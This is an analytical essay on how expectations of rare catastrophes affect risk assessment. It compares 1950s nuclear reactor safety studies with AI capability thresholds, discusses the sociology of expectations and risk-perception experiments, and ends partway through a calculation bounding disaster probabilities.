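# Expectations of Rare Catastrophic Capabilities in New Technologies and Their Effect on Risk Assessment

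## What a rare catastrophic capability is and how risk assessment treats it

A rare catastrophic capability is something a technology could do, or allow people to do, that would cause very great harm but that people expect to happen seldom or never. A nuclear reactor has one if it could spread its radioactive contents over a city, and an AI model would have one if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. When such a technology is new, there are no disasters to count, so regulators, companies and insurers rely on expectations. An expectation here is a shared, publicly stated belief about what the technology will be able to do, which people act on before anyone has tested it. Nuclear officials faced this problem in the 1950s and AI companies face it now, but they have handled it differently.

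In July 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (1957) told Congress that the worst accident scenario its advisers could construct for a large reactor might kill about 3,400 people and injure about 43,000. It had no comparable figure for the probability of such an accident. Some of the experts it consulted declined to give one, and the others' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor, a ten-thousand-fold spread. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability (quoted in Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

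AI companies have mostly started their risk assessments with what a model might help someone do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below a stated threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Neither condition depended on an estimate of how likely a disaster was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, dates a substantial revision of the policy to February 2026. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such thresholds are the most common approach in AI developers' safety frameworks. Unlike the officials of 1957, who had a figure for the harm but not for the probability, a company using a threshold measures ability and leaves both harm and probability to the judgement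 of the staff who set the threshold.

### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is a hazard, in the ordinary safety-engineering sense, when it is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an advanced AI system is safe, observes that work in its field concentrates on hazardous capabilities. Risk also depends on safeguards. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and conclude that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

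Their formal definition, now standard in nuclear regulation, is the risk triplet: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The assessor lists scenarios s₁ to s_N and gives each a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

Kaplan and Garrick, in a footnote, define a hazard as the set of scenarios and their consequences without the probabilities, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. The 1957 figures are close to a hazard in this sense.

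How much harm makes a capability catastrophic is a matter of convention, and conventions differ widely. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use the term for something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The reactor accident in the 1957 study meets the second definition but falls far short of the first.

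An assessor who wants a single number can calculate the expected loss by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the products. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives expected loss, measured in damage per year, as an often-used definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick find this definition misleading because it equates a rare, enormous accident with a frequent, small one. They prefer to keep the whole risk curve, which shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

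All of this requires probabilities, which the economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 are often unavailable. He kept the word "risk" for cases where people can know the odds, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from long records, as with house fires. He called the remaining cases uncertainty, and later writers call them Knightian uncertainty. In terms of the triplet, the assessor can fill in the scenarios and the damage but has no sound basis for the probabilities. Deep uncertainty is a worse state, in which the assessor cannot confidently list the probabilities or, sometimes, even the possible events.

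Kaplan and Garrick would reject Knight's distinction. They separate frequency, which can in principle be counted over repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning means being as confident that it will win as that a coupon drawn blindly from 1,000, numbered 1 to 1,000, will be numbered 632 or lower. People can have this kind of confidence about an event that has never happened, so when data are scarce, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Kaplan and Garrick also include uncertainty about the frequency itself in the table, as a range of possible frequencies with a weight on each. They hold that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probability.

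The responses of the experts in 1957 are hard to reconcile with that last claim. They had presumably seen much the same short record of reactor operation, yet they either declined to estimate the probability or gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten thousand. A defender can reply that their background knowledge differed, which may be true but is little help to a regulator who has to choose a number. The experts did all agree that the probability was "exceedingly low", which is the kind of result that Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, assigns to qualitative assessment rather than to analysis that yields figures.

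### Two hazards with the same expected loss

Here is an invented example. Hazard A has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. The expected losses are

A: 1/100 × 10 = 0.1 deaths a year

B: 1/1,000,000 × 100,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

The two risks are equal on this measure, so an assessor with money to reduce only one of them has no basis for choosing. Now suppose the probability for B is too high or too low by a factor of 1,000.

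| True yearly probability of B | Expected loss from B (deaths a year) | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 times larger |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 times smaller |

Depending on which row of the table is correct, hazard B is either far more urgent than hazard A or barely worth discussing. A's estimated probability of 1 in 100 cannot be too low by a factor of 1,000, because the true probability would then exceed 1. Experience also corrects mistakes about A fairly quickly, because a century of records has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such accident. For B, even if the worst row is correct, the chance of a century without an accident is about 90 percent, so a clean record does little to show which row is correct.

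An error that could go either way does not cancel out. An assessor who gives the three rows equal weight gets an average expected loss from B of about 33 deaths a year, more than 300 times the figure for A, and practically all of it comes from the top row. If the assessor is instead nearly sure of the middle row and gives the top one a weight of only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from B still doubles, to 0.2. This is a good reason to take rare catastrophes seriously when nobody knows their probability well. It is also a weakness of the measure, because anyone who persuades the assessor to give the top row even a small weight has more or less settled the ranking.

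Hellman, who applies probabilistic methods to the failure of nuclear deterrence, argues that a risk estimate can be useful even if it is only accurate to within a factor of ten or a hundred. This holds when the options differ by more than the error in the estimate, but A and B start out equal, so almost any error would decide between them.

### Three ways to assess hazard B

A consequence-only assessment estimates how bad the worst case would be, without a usable estimate of its probability. For a reactor, the assessor looks for the quantity of radioactive material, the weather that would carry it furthest and the number of people downwind. In the invented example, this method gives 100,000 deaths for B and 10 for A, whichever row of the table is true.

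Some decisions require only an estimate of how bad an accident could be. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter in the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, describes congressional hearings in 1956 on liability for reactor accidents. Officials testified that the risk was extremely remote and that they lacked solid data on its probability, but they still asked for government cover. For Senator Henry Jackson, the important thing was "not how many accidents occur, but the total damages". That reasoning is sound for deciding who pays after a disaster, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend on preventing one, or whether A should get the money first. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, objected in 1972 that another study of consequences alone would leave "the risk still unquantified".

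Worst-case estimates are also less certain than they look, because they depend on what their makers choose to include. In 1956 the Commission estimated that a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity could cause at most $900 million in property damage. A year later it estimated about $7 billion for a reactor that was smaller, by the Commission's own conversion between heat and electricity. Most of the $7 billion came from assumed contamination of land.

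Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the sequences of failures that lead to an accident and calculates the probability and consequences of each. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures and errors that could cause a system to fail. An assessor who applies PRA to hazard B looks for the paths to the 100,000 deaths and the weakest link in each. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history, counts this as a main benefit because it shows the analyst where a plant is vulnerable and where spending would help most, which can be valuable even if the final probability estimate is poor.

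The final probability can be very inaccurate. For example, an accident might require two cooling pumps to fail, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. An assessor who assumes the failures are independent multiplies the probabilities and gets 1 in 1,000,000. But if a maintenance mistake disables both pumps together once in 10,000 demands, the true figure is about a hundred times higher, and the assessor can't detect the omission from the calculation alone. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several devices the assessor assumed would fail independently. (These numbers are also invented, though Bartel uses badly maintained pumps to explain the idea.)

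Kaplan and Garrick knew the objection that any list of scenarios is finite and may omit the dangerous one. They add a line to the table for "other" scenarios, and the assessor estimates its probability from the fact that none of them has occurred yet. This doesn't seem to have settled the objection, since Garrick, in a later paper, ranks incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. Wellock notes that regulators once set an informal goal of 1 in 10 million for any single type of severe accident, and that confirming it for one type would have taken generations of operating experience. For AI, Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees (which run forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes) give much insight on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political events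 and their interactions as well as broken components.

A threshold-based assessment requires action once a capability appears. The assessor runs a capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI system can do a specified dangerous task or help someone do it, and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. For hazard B, the assessor only has to determine whether the technology can do the thing yet. The rule requires nothing extra until it can, and then requires the full safeguards, whether the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The method is attractive because the million-fold spread in the table no longer affects the decision.

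*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since malicious people may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences in the meantime. Thresholds can also be too lax, because assessors test only for the tasks someone thought to list, and a danger outside the list triggers nothing. The paper proposes first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then modelling the steps from capability to harm, and setting the threshold where the estimated risk would stay below the limit. That seems right in principle, but it requires estimating the same probabilities that made hazard B hard to assess. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls comprehensive models of this kind extremely difficult to build and recommends starting with a few scenarios.

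Before PRA, reactor regulators also used a yes-or-no rule. They required a plant to withstand its design-basis accidents, the ones engineers judged credible. Bartel explains that loss of outside electrical power was considered credible and a meteor strike was not. Like a capability threshold, this rule sorted cases into two groups, but it did so by an unquantified judgement of likelihood rather than by what a system can do.

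### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence can establish all three parts of the risk triplet (scenario, likelihood and consequences) for a disaster that has never occurred. Field studies and experiments on how people form expectations can show that believing a catastrophe is coming changes what people measure and fund, but not whether the belief is true. Mathematical argument can establish how much the absence of past disasters proves and how strong an assumption is needed to defend a figure like 1 in a billion, but the assumption has to come from elsewhere.

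The nuclear archives record what officials calculated, doubted and chose not to publish, so they are good evidence of how assessors behave under pressure. But they cover only one technology in a few institutions, so a parallel with AI needs its own support. The accident record is the only source of actual frequencies for checking old estimates of severe reactor accidents, and the check is rough because there have been few such accidents.

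Surveys of AI experts measure belief and disagreement. A median forecast of catastrophe is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, meaning a degree of confidence, not a frequency. Capability evaluations provide evidence about what can go wrong, as do uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous or proxy task with and without an AI system. Success at a task shows that a model can do it under the test conditions, but failure is weaker evidence of inability because a better-designed test might have elicited the ability. Neither result shows how often people would attempt the real task or succeed at it. Applying nuclear and insurance methods to AI can show whether the methods are workable and which inputs are missing. If experts guessed the inputs, the resulting probability is still a guess, however many steps the calculation has.

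## How expectations of catastrophe form: field studies and experiments

Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how beliefs about a technology's future influence people before anyone can test those beliefs. They have mostly studied hopes, such as those for new medicines and materials, but the process they describe requires only a claim about the future that other people take seriously, which can be a warning. Psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to dread, to small probabilities and to dangers missing from a list. The field studies follow real organisations for years but can't isolate a cause, as the experiments can. Most participants in the experiments, however, are students and survey volunteers.

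### From promise to requirement

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) follows expectations in a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements. Researchers say what a technology could do, which attracts attention and money. If enough people accept the claim, it becomes an agenda that determines which problems to work on. By then investors, regulators and rival firms have made plans that depend on it, so the researchers have to deliver what they promised and the others feel they have to take part.

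Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes this as a cycle. A promise gives a field some credibility, and therefore some time. Eventually the funders want a result. It can be far from what the researchers promised, as long as it justifies another round of funding. Without a result, the cycle usually ends.

Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, went through all of these steps. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy officials about it and held focus groups with the public. In the 1990s its advocates promised limitless supplies of organs. Brown (2003) reports in *Hope Against Hype* that these hopes served to justify primate experiments that were among the most severe UK law permits, because the rules weighed harm to the animals against expected benefit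 to patients. A member of the regulatory body later called the potential benefits "grossly overestimated". Another recalled that success had seemed "just around the corner". The animal results stayed poor, and the drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran almost overnight. Following van Lente, Brown argues that the change was sudden because advocates have to promise more as doubts grow to keep their backers, until they can't keep it up.

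An official assessment of costs and benefits had included the promise before anyone had shown that it could be kept. Sociologists call such expectations performative. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word for utterances like "I promise to feed the cat", which make a promise instead of describing one. Nerlich (2017) explains in *Promises, promises, promises* that sociologists use it more loosely, to mean that a public picture of the future leads people to act now, by investing or regulating, even if nobody has literally promised anything. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the growing field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

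A performative expectation need not come true. The philosopher Nordmann (2007) points out in *If and Then* that Moore's law, the forecast of exponential growth in computing power, held for decades partly because the computer industry used it as a plan. Xenotransplantation also had money and official support, but the promised organs never arrived. An assessor therefore can't infer from an expectation's influence whether it is true.

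### Warnings that follow the same steps

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a world war that ends after atomic bombs cause mass destruction. Audétat recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and that it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others had to develop such a bomb before the Nazi regime did.

The threshold policies of AI companies fit the same pattern. People warned that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, researchers studied how to test for that ability, and the test became a requirement before a company releases a model. Hopes and fears also reinforce each other. Brown argues that claims of enormous potential in biotechnology heightened worries that it would go badly wrong, since anything that powerful could presumably do great damage. Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, observes that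 an uncertain future requires urgency whether people present it as an opportunity or as a threat.

Warnings differ from promises at the last step of the cycle. Someone who promises a cure must eventually produce one, and backers can see when it hasn't come. But people who warn of a rare catastrophe don't expect it in most years, so they and the sceptics both predict the same thing for the next decade, that no catastrophe will happen. Funders can still ask for intermediate results, such as a demonstration that the technology can do part of what people fear. Without such results, a mistaken warning can last much longer than a mistaken promise, and a correct warning can go unconfirmed for just as long.

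Vagueness may also affect promises and warnings in the same way. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of two fields of nanotechnology, found that open-ended promises were powerful in policy debates but left firms reluctant to invest, because nobody had specified what customers would want. A warning that a technology could "end civilisation" may likewise get ministers' attention but give engineers nothing to test.

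Audétat's main example of a successful warning is the September 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation. They started from a standard list of about 900 occupations and found 702 that suited their method. A few months later a headline announced that "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". The headline omitted "at risk" and the restriction to the United States, and added a date. Banks and consultancies followed with larger claims. A 2014 Pew Research Center report, in which experts expected new jobs to balance the losses, had almost no effect in the media. A later review examined about 200 reports on the future of work published from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds of them in the last two years. In 2018 the OECD put the share of US jobs at risk at 9 percent.

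Audétat attributes the success of the gloomy version to competition for attention. Promoters of new technology had spent years promising cures for cancer and an end to ageing, and eventually these promises seemed too optimistic to be credible. Stories of disruption sounded more believable and were more dramatic, and they came mainly from large technology companies. The tone calmed after March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke.

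This history is plausible, but it is a weak test of the claim that pessimism spreads better than optimism. Audétat doesn't compare how gloomy and hopeful stories of similar quality spread. The Pew report differed from the Oxford study in mood, but it also lacked a striking number. Losing jobs to automation is also a different kind of harm from a rare disaster. Audétat cites experts who called the idea of general artificial intelligence groundless, a judgement that progress since 2022 has made very hard to defend.

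### Grey goo

One feared capability of nanotechnology lost credibility within about twenty years. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* explains that one rogue machine would hardly matter, because it could process only a tiny amount of material. But the number of machines would double with each round of copying. Drexler supposed that a round takes 1,000 seconds, so in ten hours a single machine would go through 36 doublings and become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. His machines were mostly diamond, which is pure carbon, and they could get carbon from wood, sugar or people. The imagined result was "grey goo", a mass of machines that had consumed everything living.

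The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on the premise that someone could build a machine that feeds and copies itself in the open. The computer scientist Bill Joy publicized the danger in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and specialists then disputed the premise. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers could not place atoms one by one as the scheme required. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no prospect of self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, and that building a dangerous one would take deliberate and difficult engineering.

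Fear of grey goo faded, although nobody had proved it impossible, because no one could show how existing laboratory work could lead to the feared machine, and because the person most associated with the idea no longer thought an accident likely. Discussion of nanotechnology's risks moved towards the toxicity of nanoparticles, which researchers could measure.

### Speculation, hype and the burden of proof

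Nordmann mainly criticizes arguments of the form "if a certain technology becomes possible, then we face a grave question that needs attention now." The speaker starts with a bare possibility and ends up treating the technology as on its way, without offering any evidence that it is. One such argument is that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some advocates shorten this and accuse anyone who doubts the research today of being complicit in deaths.

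Nordmann also calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people waste on incredible futures. Nordmann cites global warming as a future threat that people handled properly, because they first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it. Nordmann therefore objects to skipping the "if", not to concern about the future in general.

One of Nordmann's examples was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this turned a lack of certainty into a reason for concern. In 2026, AI researchers disagree about whether such systems are a few years or a few decades away, and Bostrom's advice now looks sound. But the argument for worrying about grey goo had much the same form, and nothing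 came of it. Assessors can't decide which warning to believe from the form of the argument alone, so they need the evidence about the "if" that Nordmann asked for.

Urueña (2022) distinguishes four modes of anticipation and argues that Nordmann's critique overlooks this variety. This matters for risk assessment because an engineer can work through an unlikely accident to find gaps in a safety plan without expecting the accident to happen.

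Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, makes a related complaint about critics of technology. He uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the promoter's account of what a product can do but replaces the benefits with disasters. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to AI. On this view, someone who warns that a chatbot will brainwash an electorate has believed the marketing claims about its abilities. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post from an education policy centre, Vinsel complained in 2024 that researchers who deplore the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few people use yet instead of the ones already causing harm.

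Vinsel's complaint is useful advice about sources, because an assessor who takes the description of a dangerous capability from a company's publicity has no independent evidence for it. But a promoter's claim can still be true, in which case a critic who repeats it is also right.

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. Six months before the disaster, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets, warned managers in a memo that faulty seals could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. The day before the launch, freezing temperatures were forecast, and Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. NASA officials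 objected with open disdain, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

The engineers were sincere and right, and whether the seals would hold did not depend on the managers' schedule or anyone's reputation. A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A speaker's interests may also conflict. An AI company that describes its product as dangerous may attract both investors and regulators.

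Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who want to dismiss a warning of extinction therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than those who issue it. Nordmann considers a similar reversal of the burden a trick. Both have a point, because a small weight on Hazard B's highest probability was enough to decide the ranking in the previous section.

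Price discusses an extreme version of this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. He replies that assessors have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Relying on expertise works well for *Challenger*, where the engineers had designed the part that failed, but it is harder with a technology nobody has built. The example also relies on hindsight, and Price doesn't count the warnings that came to nothing, so the case can't show how often a warning like Boisjoly's should stop a launch.

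### Dread and small probabilities

People's ratings of risk depend on more than the number of deaths they expect. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine seven-point scales, including whether people choose the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, and how much people dread it. The ratings fell into two main groups, which later researchers called dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear power was at or near the extreme on almost every scale.

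*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors rated 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The professionals ranked it twentieth, and their ratings closely followed annual deaths. Yet the League members and students also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. Their estimate for a particularly disastrous year was about a hundred times higher. They knew that the industry was killing few people and were rating a catastrophe they thought it might cause. They disagreed with the professionals because the two groups were answering different questions about risk, not simply because one had misread the record.

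Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with a modern American sample in *What Makes Risk Acceptable?* (2016) and found broadly similar dimensions. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg criticizes the usual practice of averaging ratings across people before comparing hazards, which makes dread and unfamiliarity look like very strong predictors. They explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual answers. They are therefore much better at predicting which technologies a society will fear than how much one person will fear them.

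Dread might also make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1 percent chance | To avoid a 99 percent chance |
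|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1 to 99 percent, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid a shock rose by less than half. If people treat catastrophes like the shock, they will spend about as much to prevent an unlikely disaster as a likely one. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested no probability below 1 percent and the shocks were imaginary.

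The replication record is mixed. In another of the 2001 experiments, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The share choosing the kiss was 30 percent when both were certain and 65 percent when each had a 1 percent chance. Klein and colleagues repeated this choice with more than 7,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018) and did not find the effect; the small difference they found was in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the shock experiment.

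Researchers also disagree about why people neglect probability. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), argue that people can easily multiply a probability by a sum of money but not by an object or an experience, even when they have only mild feelings about it. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz give emotion a larger role in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014). They found that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between equivalent losses of money. A catastrophe is both frightening and hard to price, so either explanation would predict some neglect of its probability. The difference matters in practice because, if McGraw and colleagues are right, putting the harm into numbers should reduce that neglect.

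### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree can lead people to overlook whatever it omits. For *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Ninety-three people estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 people, saw trees missing three of the named branches.

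Anyone who noticed that branches were missing from the tree should have added those branches' share of failures to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed 0.39 of all failures to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined, and 0.08 to other problems. When those three branches were missing, other problems should have received 0.39 + 0.08 = 0.47.

| Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it did receive |
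|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.08 |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Experienced mechanics did the same. In their case "all other problems" received about half of what it should have.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but cast doubt on its explanation. *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) found it among hospitality managers judging why restaurants fail. *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) showed that people had not forgotten all the missing causes. A person who sees no branch for the battery may count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. Some of the lost probability has therefore only moved to another branch, which makes the result a little less alarming.

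Even so, the experiments suggest that people who use judgement to fill in Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios will make it too small. The early reactor studies did leave out important causes of accidents. But the experiments used a car that won't start, which is a familiar problem with a long record, and assessors of a new technology have no such record to draw on when they look for missing branches.

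Stories may help people think of possible harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group named possible harms after reading a story, another after reading and discussing it, and a control group after doing neither. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types and measured their spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for those who only read and 3.70 for those who also discussed the story, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm. Most of the control group's answers were about damage to health, loss of services or loss of privacy. Only people in the discussion group mentioned political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

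The experiment measured the range of harms people named, and a longer list can include dangers that will never materialise. It also concerned everyday medical AI. A story about extinction might likewise lead people to consider more kinds of harm, or it might fix their attention on one.

### Whether catastrophe stories displace other concerns

Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence and human extinction may distract from pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence.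 Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. These readers did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, and in the third experiment people in every group rated such harms as more likely than existential ones.

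In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. In the third experiment, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The earlier drop may well have been due to chance. Still, the wording in Hoes and Gilardi's results, "no consistent evidence" of distraction, is a safer conclusion than their title.

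*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as support for the view that one worry about AI usually adds to another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy groups, tested messages about AI and found that public concern rises when a message deals with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They report that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. Their findings are consistent with the headline experiments, in which ordinary harms continued to concern the public, although their work did not replicate those experiments.

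Neither study required participants to make trade-offs. A survey respondent can raise the scores for both extinction and bias, but a safety team with ten testers has to take some of them off one problem to work on the other. Professional assessors might also respond differently from survey volunteers because they have training, written procedures and managers, and they return to the same subject for years instead of reading five headlines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used participants closer to professional assessors, randomly giving AI experts one of four readings, three of them warnings about technology. It was designed to compare their reactions to the arguments and did not observe what they test or fund.

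*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also takes the headline experiments as evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To show such an effect on a budget, a researcher would have to establish that warnings led to spending on preventing catastrophes and that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds it doubtful that warnings increased AI investment in general. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both the investment and the fear.

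Promises raise the same problem. Brown reports that in 2003 the UK Department of Health promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy research, six months after regulators had suspended trials because two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. Critics said the plan distracted attention from basic services. Testing that claim would require knowing what the department would otherwise have done with the money.

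## What calculation can show about events that have never happened

Assessors can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened in two ways. They can calculate an upper limit from the disaster-free record, though the record usually proves very little. They can also calculate the probability from a theory of how the disaster would happen, which may give a much lower figure, but the theory may be wrong.

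### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so

95 percent upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

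Fifty years without an event therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 6 percent. Reactor regulators once set an informal goal of 1 in 10 million per year, and supporting that figure would require 30 million event-free reactor-years. Four hundred reactors running at once would need 75,000 years to accumulate that many.

A record without accidents can only set an upper limit on the probability of one. A machine that cannot fail and one that fails once a century on average will usually have the same record after 50 years. Such a record also does little to change an existing opinion. If an assessor considers yearly probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 equally likely for Hazard B, a century without an accident lowers the probability that the higher figure is correct from 50 percent to only 47.5 percent.

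The formula also assumes that p stays the same. A larger reactor or a more capable AI model may have a different p, in which case the trouble-free years of its predecessors don't count towards n.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Figures like one in a billion have to come from an argument instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so

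P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) = P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The same holds for "not A", which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. Then

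P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

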